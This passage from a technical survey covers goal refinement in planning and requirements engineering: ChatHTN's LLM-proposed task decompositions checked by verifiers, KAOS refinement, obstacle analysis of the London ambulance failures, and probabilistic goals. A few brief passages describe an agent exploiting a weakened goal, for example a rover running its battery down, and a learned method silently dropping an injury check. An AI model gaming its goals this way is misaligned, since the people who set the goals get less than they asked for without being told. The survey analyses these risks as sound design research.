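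A task's name alone doesn't specify what the task should achieve, so ChatHTN gives every compound task preconditions and effects. The effect of rescuing a survivor, for example, is that the survivor is at the safe haven. The planner sends ChatGPT these annotations, the current state and the available actions, then uses a second prompt to turn the reply into a list of actions in a fixed format.

ChatHTN checks the steps ChatGPT returns for a task $t$ by inserting a verifier task after them. The verifier is an action that changes nothing and has the effects of $t$ as its preconditions. If the steps didn't produce those effects, the planner can't perform the verifier and rejects the decomposition. ChatHTN also puts verifiers after methods written by people, because the researchers found to their surprise that methods which always gave correct plans by themselves sometimes gave wrong ones when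 combined with ChatGPT's steps.

ChatHTN was tested on one problem in each of three domains: logistics, a household robot, and search and rescue. Each test removed either a single method or every method for one task, and gave the planner up to five attempts. It found a plan in every result listed for these tests, though in one case only on the fifth attempt. When the problems were made unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, and ChatHTN rejected them all. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but one problem per domain is too few to measure its reliability. They used GPT-4-turbo, which is now an old model, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model proposes the steps.

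The guarantee is that, in any plan ChatHTN returns, the annotated effects of each compound task hold in the predicted state at the moment its steps end. It leaves several things open:

- ChatHTN may fail to find a plan that exists, and may succeed on one run and fail on the next.
- A later task can undo an earlier one. If the list is "stow the mast" and then "image site C", both verifiers succeed and the plan still ends with the mast up. GDP would have caught this, because it tests the whole goal again.
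- The steps only have to produce the effects that somebody wrote down. An engineer's method for rescuing survivors might include a check for injuries before lifting anyone. If no effect or precondition mentions it, ChatGPT can leave it out and the plan will pass.

HTN planning normally restricts an agent to procedures that a person has written. Where ChatHTN calls the language model, it does not apply that restriction and tests the outcome instead.

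Calling a language model takes seconds and costs money, while applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, therefore made ChatHTN keep what it learns. Once ChatGPT's steps have passed the verifier, the program works backwards from the task's effects to find what must be true at the start. For each action, it removes from the list of needed conditions those that the action adds, and puts in the action's preconditions:

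$$g_i = (g_{i+1} \setminus \text{add}_i) \cup \text{pre}_i$$

Suppose a drone picks up a survivor called Maria, flies her to the safe haven and unloads her. Before the drone can unload her, Maria must be in the drone and the drone must be at the haven. Before the flight, she must be in the drone, wherever it is. Before the pickup, she and the drone must be in the same place. The program then replaces Maria, the drone and the place with variables to get a method it can reuse for the next survivor without calling ChatGPT again.

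The formula ignores what actions delete, so a learned method could fail when two of its variables stand for the same object. The verifier would still catch the failure. Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the planner on 10 random problems in each of two domains, removing one method at a time. With learning, it made fewer calls to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems. They deleted the learned methods after each problem, so the reduction came from repetition within single problems. An agent that kept the methods between problems would probably make even fewer calls, but it would also repeat any shortcut that the verifier had missed. If ChatGPT left out the injury check when it planned Maria's rescue, the agent would leave it out of every later rescue too.

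More recent work uses language models in other parts of the planner. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) uses them to generate heuristics. This is safer in one respect, because a poor heuristic can slow the search or lead to a worse plan but doesn't add steps that the methods forbid. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) uses them to generate experience, and a program learns task knowledge from it. Like ChatHTN, it annotates each task with preconditions and effects, so the program can check whether it has accomplished a compound task, predict the resulting state and learn new methods.

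## How do requirements engineers refine a goal without losing its meaning?

Requirements engineers specify a system before it is built, when they don't yet know what will happen or who will do which part of the work. They therefore need subgoals that guarantee the goal in every possible course of events, whereas ChatHTN's verifier tests a task's steps against only one predicted course. Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas published KAOS, a method for finding such subgoals, in 1993.

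In KAOS a system includes people and devices as well as software, so an ambulance dispatching system includes the person who takes the call and the crew that drives. Engineers find a goal's subgoals by asking how the system could meet it, and find its parent goal by asking why it matters. They keep refining until each remaining goal is one that a single agent, human or machine, can take responsibility for. They call such a goal a requirement if the agent is part of the new software. If the agent is a person or an existing device, they call the goal an expectation, and they generally can't enforce it.

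In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde separates all of these from domain properties, which are statements of fact about the world. Engineers can negotiate, strengthen or weaken a goal, but they cannot change a domain property.

### Goals as formulas over time

Engineers can state a goal in ordinary language and add a formula only where the goal is critical enough to justify the effort. The formulas use the operators $\Diamond$ and $\Box$ from earlier, with three additions. $P \Rightarrow Q$ is short for $\Box(P \rightarrow Q)$, so whenever $P$ holds, $Q$ must hold. $\Diamond_{\le d}\ P$ means $P$ becomes true within time $d$. $P\ \mathcal{W}\ N$ means $P$ stays true until $N$ becomes true, or forever if $N$ never does.

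| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | $C \Rightarrow \Diamond T$ | After a report of an incident, an ambulance is on the scene within 14 minutes |
| Cease | $C \Rightarrow \Diamond \neg T$ | Once the rover has its picture, the mast eventually comes down |
| Maintain | $C \Rightarrow T\ \mathcal{W}\ N$, or $C \Rightarrow T$ | A mobilized ambulance stays mobilized until it reaches the scene |
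| Avoid | $C \Rightarrow \neg T\ \mathcal{W}\ N$, or $C \Rightarrow \neg T$ | While the mast is up, the rover doesn't drive |

A system satisfies a goal only if every behaviour it can produce satisfies the goal's formula. This is a much stronger requirement than in classical planning, where one working plan is enough.

### What makes a refinement correct

A set of subgoals $SG_1, \dots, SG_n$ correctly refines a goal $G$, given the known domain properties $Dom$, if it meets three conditions:

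$$\begin{aligned}
&\{SG_1, \dots, SG_n, Dom\} \models G && \text{(completeness)}\\
&\{SG_1, \dots, SG_n, Dom\} \not\models \text{false} && \text{(consistency)}\\
&\{SG_j : j \ne i\} \cup Dom \not\models G \text{ for each } i && \text{(minimality)}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the scientists must have the image of site A within 8 hours of requesting it. An engineer refines this goal into two subgoals: the rover photographs A within 6 hours of the request, and it transmits each image within 1 hour of taking it. The domain property is that a transmitted image reaches the scientists within another hour. The times add up to 8 hours, so the refinement is complete. If the engineer forgets the transmission subgoal, as in the faulty task method in the previous section, the proof fails, and the engineer can find the gap before anyone builds the rover.

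Completeness means that any behaviour that meets the subgoals also meets the goal, as long as the domain properties hold. Behaviour that meets the goal can still miss a subgoal, as when the rover takes the picture after 7 hours but the scientists have it before the deadline. A correct refinement can therefore make a goal stricter but, unlike generalization, never looser.

The subgoals must be consistent because anything follows from a contradiction, so contradictory subgoals would entail $G$. But consistent subgoals can still be useless. For example, "photograph A within 6 hours of a request" and "never photograph A" are consistent, because both hold if nobody ever asks for a picture. They also entail $G$, because they can both hold only if there are no requests, and then $G$ holds trivially. Neither subgoal alone entails $G$, so this refinement passes all three tests unless the engineer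 includes a domain property that requests do occur.

Minimality excludes unnecessary requirements. A second photograph taken as a precaution counts as unnecessary, because the logic assumes that the rover succeeds with the first.

### Refinement patterns

Proving each refinement from scratch takes expert work, and a failed proof gives little clue to what is missing. Darimont and van Lamsweerde published a catalogue of refinement patterns in 1996 to avoid this. Somebody proves a pattern once, and engineers then reuse it by filling in the letters. These three patterns all refine an achievement goal $C \Rightarrow \Diamond T$:

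| Pattern | Subgoals and domain properties |
|---|---|
| Milestone | $C \Rightarrow \Diamond M$ and $M \Rightarrow \Diamond T$ |
| Guard | $C \Rightarrow \Diamond D$, $\ C \wedge D \Rightarrow \Diamond T$ and $C \Rightarrow C\ \mathcal{W}\ T$ |
| Cases | $C \wedge K_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond T_1$, $\ C \wedge K_2 \Rightarrow \Diamond T_2$ and $T_1 \vee T_2 \Rightarrow \Diamond T$, where exactly one of $K_1$ and $K_2$ holds |

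The rover's refinement above uses the milestone pattern twice, with time limits, because "photographed" and "transmitted" are both stages on the way to "delivered". In the ambulance system, engineers refine by cases, with one case for an ambulance on the road and another for an ambulance at its station.

In van Lamsweerde's diagram of the case pattern, the last formula has "and" where the table has "or". This is probably a misprint, because only one case has to arise. Suppose the rover can send an image through an orbiter or directly to Earth. If it uses the orbiter, $T_1$ becomes true but $T_2$ may never become true, and the formula with "and" would not let us conclude anything about $T$. An engineer who copied the diagram would repeat this gap in every refinement by cases.

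The guard pattern is for goals that have to wait for something. Its proof has three steps:

1. Suppose $C$ is true in state $s_i$. By the first subgoal, $D$ is true in some state $s_j$, which is $s_i$ or a later one.
2. By the third subgoal, $C$ stays true from $s_i$ on unless $T$ becomes true. So either $T$ becomes true by $s_j$, which meets the goal, or $C$ is still true in $s_j$.
3. If $C$ is still true, then $C$ and $D$ are both true in $s_j$, and by the second subgoal $T$ is true in $s_j$ or later.

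At site C, let $C$ be "the rover is parked at the site without its picture", $D$ "the site is in sunlight" and $T$ "the rover has its picture". The subgoals are that the sun reaches the site, that the rover takes the picture when it is parked there in sunlight, and that it stays parked until it has the picture. An engineer could easily leave out the last one. The rover might then arrive at noon, when the site is in shadow, and leave at one to recharge, before the sun reaches the site at two. Both remaining subgoals would still be met, because the sun did reach the site and the rover was never parked there in sunlight.

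A program can find such cases by searching for a sequence of states, up to a chosen length, that makes the formula $SG_1 \wedge \dots \wedge SG_n \wedge Dom \wedge \neg G$ true. Any sequence it finds is a counterexample and may suggest the missing subgoal. If it finds none, a longer counterexample may still exist.

### When an assumption about the world is false

Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, discuss an example that another researcher took from a real aircraft incident. The goal is that reverse thrust, which slows the plane after landing, is available whenever the plane is moving on the runway:

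$$\text{MovingOnRunway} \Rightarrow \text{ReverseThrustEnabled}$$

The software can't directly detect whether the plane is on the runway. The engineers therefore assume that the wheels turn whenever it is there, and require the software to enable reverse thrust whenever the wheels turn. The refinement is correct by the milestone pattern. But on a wet runway the plane can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning its wheels. The software then leaves reverse thrust off, as its requirement allows, while the plane is moving on the runway and needs it.

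Every component can work correctly in this case. *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) refines the requirement further, so that a sensor emits pulses exactly when the wheels turn and the autopilot enables reverse thrust when it receives pulses. On the wet runway, the sensor correctly emits no pulses, so the autopilot correctly leaves reverse thrust off. Testing either part against its own subgoal would reveal no fault, because the error is in a belief about runways that no component is responsible for.

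The rover's refinement has the same weakness. If the receiving station on Earth is out of service, a transmitted image doesn't reach the scientists within an hour, and the goal fails even though the rover has met both subgoals. Engineers can look for such obstacles in advance and change the goals to allow for them, as the next section describes. They could also have the rover store and monitor the domain properties, much as Cardona-Rivera and colleagues propose for invariants, so that it could notice when meeting its subgoals no longer ensures the goal. The three conditions apply at the design stage and don't require this monitoring.

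### Which agent can take on a goal

Letier and van Lamsweerde give an exact test for whether an engineer may assign a goal to an agent. Each agent has a set of variables it can monitor and a separate set it can control, and no two agents control the same variable. At each step the agent sets its controlled variables on the basis of what it has monitored and done so far. A goal $G$ is realizable by an agent if some rule of this kind gives

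$$\text{RUN}(\text{agent}) = \text{HIST}(G)$$

where RUN is the set of all histories that can occur when the agent follows the rule, and HIST is the set of all histories that satisfy the goal.

They require equality because an agent can satisfy many goals by doing more than necessary. Their example is a mine controller that must switch on a pump when the water is high, but has no information about the water level. It could leave the pump on permanently and never break the rule. Similarly, a rover with no battery gauge could satisfy "stay parked when the charge is low" by never moving. The equality rules out assigning these goals to these agents. It concerns only what the agent could do, and an agent with several goals will usually have to be stricter than any one of them requires.

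Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent exactly when at least one of five problems is present. The rover examples below are not theirs, but the remedies come from their catalogue:

| Problem | Example for the rover | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't monitor something the goal mentions | Stop work on site C when the scientists lose interest | Add a signal, and an agent that keeps the signal accurate |
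| The agent can't control what the goal constrains | The image reaches the scientists | Split the goal at a milestone, such as "transmitted" |
| The goal depends on the future | Stay at base if a storm will arrive within three hours | Act on something that comes earlier, or weaken the timing |
| Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | Photograph site C in sunlight every day | Prevent those conditions, or weaken the goal |
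| The goal sets no time limit | Deliver the image of site A eventually | Add a deadline |

The last problem affects every plain achievement goal $\Diamond\varphi$. An agent can put off such a goal forever without violating it at any particular moment.

They apply the test to the dispatching system of the London Ambulance Service. The goal is that within 3 minutes of an urgent call, the service mobilizes an available ambulance that can reach the incident within 11 minutes. The dispatching software can't realize this. It doesn't know where the incident or the ambulances are, it doesn't control the crews, and sometimes no ambulance is near enough. Letier and van Lamsweerde resolve these problems one at a time:

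- A control assistant records the location of the incident accurately on a form.
- The software allocates an ambulance on the basis of the form, and the crew then mobilizes it.
- The service keeps an available ambulance within 11 minutes of every location.
- The software works from records of where the ambulances are, and other agents keep the records accurate.

The software only chooses an ambulance, using records that may be wrong. The finished model shows how much the original goal also depends on the control assistant, the crews and the size of the fleet. Telling the software to "send an ambulance in time" would hide those dependencies.

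### Language models that draft goal models

Building such a model by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tested whether language models can produce a first draft. In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on 34 interviews in which students asked other students what they needed from web applications. It read each transcript four turns at a time and listed the goals it found. The researchers repeated this ten times, grouped similar goals and kept one from each group. GPT-4o then wrote the refinement links between the goals as Python code, which let the researchers discard drafts whose code didn't run or whose links formed a loop.

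GPT-4o found 173 of the 249 goals that the student interviewers had listed, and 30 that they had overlooked. Sharfuddin and Breaux report that it matched 62.0% of the interviewers' goals, but that percentage is out of all 279 goals, including the 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. Out of the 249 they listed, it matched 69%.

To test the refinement links GPT-4o had drawn, they took 550 pairs of goals and judged whether one goal in each pair really refined the other. The model was right about 72.2% of them. Of the 300 pairs it had linked, 73 should not have been, and of the 250 it had left unlinked, 80 should have had a link. These judgements are uncertain. The two researchers agreed only modestly on the first 50 pairs, then wrote rules that brought them much closer, and one of them labelled the rest alone.

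Those rules are also much weaker than completeness. A pair of goals counts as a refinement if the first describes an activity in broader terms than the second, or if the second is a step in the first. In one draft, GPT-4o refined "Organize and classify incoming emails" into "Understand key points and summarize received emails", but a program could summarize every email without organizing or classifying any of them. Because the researchers judged links one at a time, their accuracy figure doesn't measure how often a set of subgoals would guarantee the parent goal.

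*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) reuses this method. Its first author checked 15 of the resulting models by hand and found 82% of the refinements accurate. The closest figure from the earlier test is probably the share of drawn links that were correct, which was 76%, so the improvement may be small.

Models also propose goals that aren't in the source documents. *SecGoal* (2026) tests how well models extract goals precise enough to formalize from documents for 15 security protocols. After seeing a few examples, GPT-5.4 found 97.60% of the goals and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 98.43%. But only 23.88% and 21.31% of what they extracted was correct, so a person would have to throw out more than three of every four proposals before starting the formal work.

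A possible remedy is to have the model propose refinements and a program check them, as in ChatHTN. *ArgRE* (2026) describes a system that does part of this. Several agents negotiate requirements, then the system arranges the accepted ones in a KAOS goal graph and applies rule-based consistency checks. To check completeness as well, a program would need each goal written as a formula. Sharfuddin and Breaux tried having GPT-4o write goals in KAOS's "Achieve" format, a first step towards formulas, but postponed this because it took extra effort.

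The check would also need domain properties. If the model supplied those too, it could make almost any refinement pass by adding a false one, such as "a summarized inbox is an organized inbox". So a person would still have to review the domain properties, even if a program checked all the logic.

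## How are goals weakened when obstacles make them unattainable?

A correct refinement guarantees a goal only while the engineers' assumptions about the world are true, and a wet runway, for example, can make them false. Van Lamsweerde and Letier attribute much of this problem to first drafts of goals, which tend to be too ideal. A draft may require an ambulance to reach every incident in time, or every reviewer of a paper to reply within four weeks, although ambulances break down and reviewers forget. Software that follows such a draft has no planned response when the goal fails. In obstacle analysis, engineers work out in advance what could prevent each goal from being met, then change the goals or the system to allow for it.

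### Deriving an obstacle

An obstacle to a goal $G$ is a condition $O$ that meets two requirements, given the domain properties $Dom$:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\{O, Dom\} \models \neg G && \text{(obstruction)}\\
&\{O, Dom\} \not\models \text{false} && \text{(domain consistency)}
\end{aligned}$$

The first requirement means that the goal fails if $O$ occurs, and the second excludes conditions that can't occur. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running at too low a pressure. A silent alarm while the device is both starting up and running would defeat this goal. But if a device by definition isn't running while it starts up, this can't happen, so it isn't an obstacle.

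Engineers can derive obstacles by negating the goal and working backwards through the domain properties. In the runway example, the engineers assumed that a plane's wheels turn whenever it moves on the runway:

1. They negate the assumption, which gives $\Diamond(\text{MovingOnRunway} \wedge \neg\text{WheelsTurning})$.
2. They look for something that must be true for the wheels to turn. One such domain property is $\text{WheelsTurning} \Rightarrow \neg\text{Aquaplaning}$, or equivalently $\text{Aquaplaning} \Rightarrow \neg\text{WheelsTurning}$.
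3. They replace $\neg\text{WheelsTurning}$ in the negation with the condition that causes it. The result is $\Diamond(\text{MovingOnRunway} \wedge \text{Aquaplaning})$.

Repeating the second and third steps with other domain properties gives two more obstacles, that the wheels aren't out and that they are blocked. The three obstacles form a complete set if the assumption must hold whenever none of them occurs. To prove this, the engineers need one more domain property, that wheels turn if they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Completeness therefore depends on what the engineers know, and an obstacle that nobody has thought of can still defeat a goal whose set of obstacles is "complete".

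The same method works for achievement goals. In *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013) start from the goal that an ambulance reaches the scene within 11 minutes of setting out. An ambulance on the scene isn't in a traffic jam, so they derive the obstacle

$$\Diamond(\text{AmbulanceMobilized} \wedge \Box_{\le 11\text{min}}\ \text{AmbulanceInTrafficJam})$$

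This obstacle covers only ambulances that sit in a jam for the whole 11 minutes. A 6-minute jam can also make an ambulance late, so the engineers need to look for cases the obstacle leaves out. Van Lamsweerde and Letier do this by writing down the remaining case, in which the goal fails but none of the listed obstacles occurs, and refining it into specific causes.

Engineers can also use an informal checklist to find obstacles. If an agent monitors something, for example, they ask whether the information could be missing, late or wrong, and if wrong, whether it could be out of date or about something else. This is quicker but doesn't guarantee correct or complete results. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting with goals that a single agent is responsible for, because their obstacles are specific enough to act on, and searching exhaustively only where the stakes are high, as with safety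 goals.

### The London ambulance failures

In October and November 1992, the computer system that dispatched London's ambulances failed twice. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed its goals, largely from the report of the official inquiry, and derived obstacles to each goal that a single agent was responsible for. They then compared the obstacles with what had happened. Their list included all the reported problems:

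- The software couldn't find a free telephone line to send orders to ambulance stations.
- Radio congestion and blind spots blocked messages.
- Crews took different vehicles from the ones the software had allocated.
- Crews forgot to press the buttons that reported their status, or pressed them in the wrong order.
- The software failed to record all the data it received.

The list also included many problems that didn't occur, such as a station printer producing an unreadable order. But van Lamsweerde and Letier had read about the failures before they wrote the goals and domain properties, so the comparison doesn't show that using the method in 1991 would have predicted them. They also applied the method to a meeting scheduler, for which another researcher had informally identified 17 obstacles. They derived all 17 and about a dozen more, which is slightly better evidence because somebody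 else had compiled the original list.

### Ways to resolve an obstacle

Many of the reported failures came from a poor response to one obstacle, in which a crew takes an order meant for another ambulance. The software then has the wrong idea of which vehicles are free. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list nine ways to resolve an obstacle and apply several of them to this one. The table gives ambulance examples, some of which concern other obstacles, and the closest operation for an agent that manages its own goals:

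| Resolution | Example | Closest agent operation |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the goal | Orders name a station but not a vehicle | Expand the parent goal in another way |
| Substitute the agent | Crews choose the vehicle instead of the software | Delegation |
| Prevent the obstacle | A barrier stops a vehicle from leaving the station without an order on its own terminal | Insertion of a goal to avoid the obstacle |
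| Change the domain | The printed order omits the address, which only the allocated vehicle's terminal shows | None |
| Weaken the goal | A mobilized ambulance reaches the scene unless it breaks down | Generalization or erosion |
| Reduce the obstacle | Managers reward crews for taking the right vehicle | None |
| Restore the goal | The software notices that a crew hasn't responded and allocates another ambulance | Insertion of a recovery goal |
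| Mitigate the effects | The crew reports the swap, and the radio operator corrects the records | Insertion of a goal to limit the damage |
| Accept the risk | The service does nothing | Identity |

Each resolution has its own drawbacks. For example, if the printed order omits the address, a crew whose terminal breaks down doesn't know where to go.

Only one row of the table weakens the original goal outright, although mitigation can involve a weaker version of it. The agent in the mortar experiment, however, responded to the shortage only by weakening its goal. An engineer would first ask whether somebody could supply more mortar (prevention) or whether a different building method would serve the same purpose (goal substitution). A designer can give an agent these options too, but a taxonomy of goal transformations doesn't include them because they change the plan, the division of work or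 the world.

Mitigation can be weak or strong. Weak mitigation ensures a weaker version of the goal when the obstacle occurs. In the meeting scheduler, someone who can no longer attend must at least send an excuse. The rover could deliver a medium-resolution image if its battery runs low, which is goal erosion under a condition the scientists have approved. Strong mitigation achieves the parent goal even though the goal itself fails. If water flows into a mine faster than the pump can remove it, the mine floods, but an alarm that gets the miners out still achieves the parent goal that nobody drowns.

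### What a weaker goal does to its neighbours

Weakening a goal usually means adding a condition under which it applies. For a mobilized ambulance $a$ and an incident $i$, the original goal is $\text{Mobilized}(a,i) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{OnScene}(a,i)$. An ambulance can break down on the way, so the engineers change this to

$$\text{Mobilized}(a,i) \wedge \big(\neg\text{Breakdown}(a)\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{OnScene}(a,i)\big) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{OnScene}(a,i)$$

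Every behaviour that satisfied the old goal satisfies the new one, as with generalization. But the new goal requires nothing after a breakdown, whereas a goal with an eroded image resolution still requires an image. An agent could also exploit the condition. If the rover's goal were to deliver the image unless its battery is low, the rover could satisfy the goal by running the battery down. Engineers therefore need to pair a weakened goal with others that limit the obstacle or deal with its effects.

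The engineers also have to carry the change through the rest of the goal model. The parent goal is that somebody comes to every reported incident. The weakened goal supports it only if the neighbouring goal becomes stricter, requiring the service to mobilize an ambulance that won't break down before it arrives. No dispatcher can guarantee this, because it depends on the future. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that the engineers must refine and weaken this stricter goal in turn. Eventually they have to weaken the parent goal or add a new one, such as sending a second ambulance.

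This step forces people to see how weakening a subgoal affects the higher-level goal they care about. The function $\beta$, which changes an agent's goal, doesn't include this step. If a rover's planner erodes the subgoal for site A, the definition of $\beta$ doesn't require checking whether the scientists can still compare the rock at the three sites.

### Deciding before the system runs

Obstacle resolution also differs from an agent's goal transformations because engineers and the people they work for choose the resolution while designing the system. Those who hold the objective can therefore reject a weaker goal before anything depends on it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier provide methods for generating resolutions but leave the choice to a separate analysis of risks and costs. They recommend not choosing too early, since an obstacle may later turn out to affect other important goals. They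 also prefer a resolution that removes several obstacles at a similar cost, and warn that a new goal may conflict with existing ones.

An agent in the field usually can't wait for a full analysis or consult everyone a change affects, but it knows which obstacle has occurred, whereas engineers have to plan for all of them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier mention separate work from 1998 in which the system detects departures from its requirements while it runs and reconciles its behavior and requirements.

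### How often will the goal hold?

To compare resolutions, engineers need to know how much each obstacle matters. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde define the probability that a goal $C \Rightarrow \Diamond T$ holds as the proportion of possible behaviours satisfying $C$ that also reach the target $T$. If the crew sets out in three of the four possible behaviours in which the software allocates an ambulance, the probability is 0.75. The definition excludes behaviours in which $C$ never occurs, because they satisfy the goal trivially and counting them would inflate the probability.

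They give each goal an estimated probability and, where a standard exists, a required one. British standards required an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. Suppose the service refines this into two subgoals, that an ambulance sets out within 3 minutes and that it arrives within another 11. In this invented case, one obstacle defeats the first subgoal in 2% of incidents, another defeats the second in 5%, and the two are independent. The probability that the service meets both subgoals is

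$$(1 - 0.02) \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$$

Each subgoal holds at least 95% of the time, but both hold together only 93.1% of the time, 1.9 percentage points below the 95% standard. The service could meet the standard by removing the first obstacle completely, which would give exactly 95%, or by cutting the second from 5% to about 3%.

The multiplication requires statistical independence, meaning that the outcome of one subgoal doesn't change the probability of the other. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde prove a weaker form of independence for the subgoals of a complete, consistent and minimal refinement, in which meeting one subgoal neither guarantees nor rules out meeting the other. They treat this as equivalent to statistical independence, which it isn't. Snow, for example, can both delay a crew's departure and slow its journey.

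In the ambulance example, assuming that the two obstacles are independent causes little error. The service meets both subgoals in 93% of cases if the obstacles never coincide, and in 95% if the first occurs only together with the second. The error can be much larger when one part of a system is a backup for another. Suppose a mine's pump fails to start in 2% of floods and its alarm fails in 5%. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.1% of floods, but if they share a cause, both can occur in up to 2%, which is 20 times as often.

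In *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004) found this kind of dependence in their own design for a mine, where the same water sensor started the pump and triggered the alarm meant to warn the miners if the pump failed.

### Near misses

The figure of 0.931 also counts only incidents in which the service meets both subgoals. A crew that takes 4 minutes to set out and 7 to drive misses the first subgoal but arrives after 11 minutes, well within the standard. The parent goal can therefore hold in a larger proportion of incidents than 0.931.

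Letier and van Lamsweerde avoid this problem by measuring quantities instead of counting successes. Each goal has quality variables, such as response time, and may have objective functions, such as the probability that the response time is at most 14 minutes. An equation links the variables of a goal to those of its subgoals:

$$\text{response time} = \text{mobilization time} + \text{expected journey time} + \text{delay on the way}$$

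From the probability distributions of the three terms, assuming that they are independent, a program can compute the distribution of the response time and then the objective functions. For the London service, the analysis sets these targets beside the existing performance:

| Response time | Existing performance | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Within 8 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| Within 14 minutes | 80% | 95% |

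The equations can also be used to calculate how much a resolution helps. Suppose the service sends a second ambulance whenever the first fails. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's model, the response time after a failure is twice the normal time plus the time it takes to notice the failure. If a normal response takes 8 minutes and the service notices a breakdown after 5, help arrives after 21 minutes. Sending a second ambulance gets help to the patient but does little to meet the 14-minute target.

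Letier and van Lamsweerde prefer such measurements to the common practice of scoring how well each design satisfies each goal and taking a weighted average. Nobody can say what it means for "fast intervention" to be satisfied to degree 0.7, or check afterwards whether the score was right. The choice of measure still matters, because a service judged only on how often it arrives within 14 minutes gains nothing by arriving after 15 minutes instead of 60. They mention average response time as an alternative and warn that the wrong objective function can lead to wrong decisions.

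The 2013 method needs fewer variables and simpler calculations but ignores near misses. Both methods depend on estimates that may be poor. In *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde include the likelihood of obstacles among the things engineers are uncertain about. In the ambulance example, if the second obstacle could have any probability between 2% and 10%, the result lies between 0.882 and 0.960, so the engineers can't tell whether the service will meet the standard.

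### Marking which requirements may give way

Some systems have to adapt to changes in their surroundings while they run, and their designers can't choose every resolution in advance. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues (2009) introduced RELAX, a requirements language for these self-adaptive systems. They argued that engineers often build this ability in an ad hoc way, and that requirements languages should express uncertainty explicitly. Engineers using RELAX mark in advance which requirements the system may loosen, and the rest remain strict. For the rover, the battery reserve could be strict while the sunset deadline could be loosened.

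Whittle and colleagues (2010) define the language's meaning in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, a designer could define "delivered by about sunset" as fully true for an image that arrives by sunset, with its truth falling steadily to 0 over the next two hours. An image that arrives 30 minutes late then satisfies the requirement to degree 0.75. This degree measures how nearly the requirement is met on one occasion, whereas a probability of 0.75 would measure how often it is met.

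With such a requirement, the designer sets in advance how far the rover may depart from the original goal, and the rover decides within that range once it knows the conditions. But the designer still has to choose how quickly the truth value falls and where it reaches 0, and these choices can determine which of two loosened requirements the rover compromises. If a late image has a truth value of 0.75 and a coarse one 0.6, the rover may choose the late image because of numbers that nobody has checked against the scientists' preferences.

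The designer must also know which requirements are likely to need loosening. In *A goal-based modeling approach to develop requirements of an adaptive system*, Cheng, Sawyer and colleagues (2009) look for sources of uncertainty with a variant of threat modelling, a method that security engineers use to list possible attacks, and then use RELAX to make the affected requirements in the goal model more flexible. This search serves the same purpose as obstacle analysis and likewise can't cover a source of uncertainty that nobody identifies. The developers illustrated RELAX with smart homes, including one that supports its resident's daily life. These examples show how to use the language but not how well the resulting systems perform.

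### Finding conflicts by program

Sometimes one goal is an obstacle to another. In a standard example, a mine's control system must turn the pump on when the water is high ($h$) and off when there is methane in the air ($m$). The two goals don't contradict each other, since a system can meet both as long as high water and methane never coincide. If they do coincide, no system can meet both. Requirements engineers call such a circumstance, here $\Diamond(h \wedge m)$, a boundary condition. In general, a boundary condition $B$ for goals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ satisfies

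$$\{B, G_1, \dots, G_n, Dom\} \models \text{false}$$

and must be possible in the domain. It also can't simply be the negation of the goals, which would be inconsistent with them in every case and tell the engineers nothing. An obstacle is the special case in which there is only one goal.

Boundary conditions are hard to find by hand because each goal looks reasonable on its own, so researchers have written programs to search for them. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) builds on earlier work, including automatic generation of obstacles (2012), conflict detection with programs that test whether a formula can be true (2016), and a genetic algorithm that evolves candidate conditions (2018). Another method from 2018 estimates how likely a conflict is by model counting, which means counting the behaviours that satisfy a formula. This estimate is good only if the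 behaviours are about equally likely.

Later methods try to search for boundary conditions more efficiently. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) repeatedly modifies candidate conditions, and *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) uses the form and meaning of the goals to guide the search. The difference between a contradiction and a boundary condition also matters for newer systems in which language models write the goals, such as ArgRE (2026), because a consistency check that looks only for outright contradictions would accept the two goals for the mine.

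Analysts identify goal conflicts, assess their likelihood and severity, and then resolve them. *ACoRe* (2023) automates the last step. For the mine, one resolution is to turn on the pump only when the water is high and there is no methane, which accepts some risk of flooding to avoid an explosion. Another is to keep the pump running despite the methane, and a third is to evacuate the miners when there is both high water and methane. A program can check that each resolution removes the conflict, but the two original goals don't specify whether a flood is worse than an explosion, or what it costs to evacuate the mine. People have to supply that information, either by choosing among the proposals or by giving the program a measure of severity beforehand.

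## When is a changed goal still the same objective?

When people settle a conflict like the one in the mine, they can judge whether the new goals still serve their purpose. An agent that changes a goal in the field usually can't consult them, so it needs a test it can apply alone. It could compare the outcomes that would satisfy the old goal with those that would satisfy the new one.

### Goals as sets of outcomes

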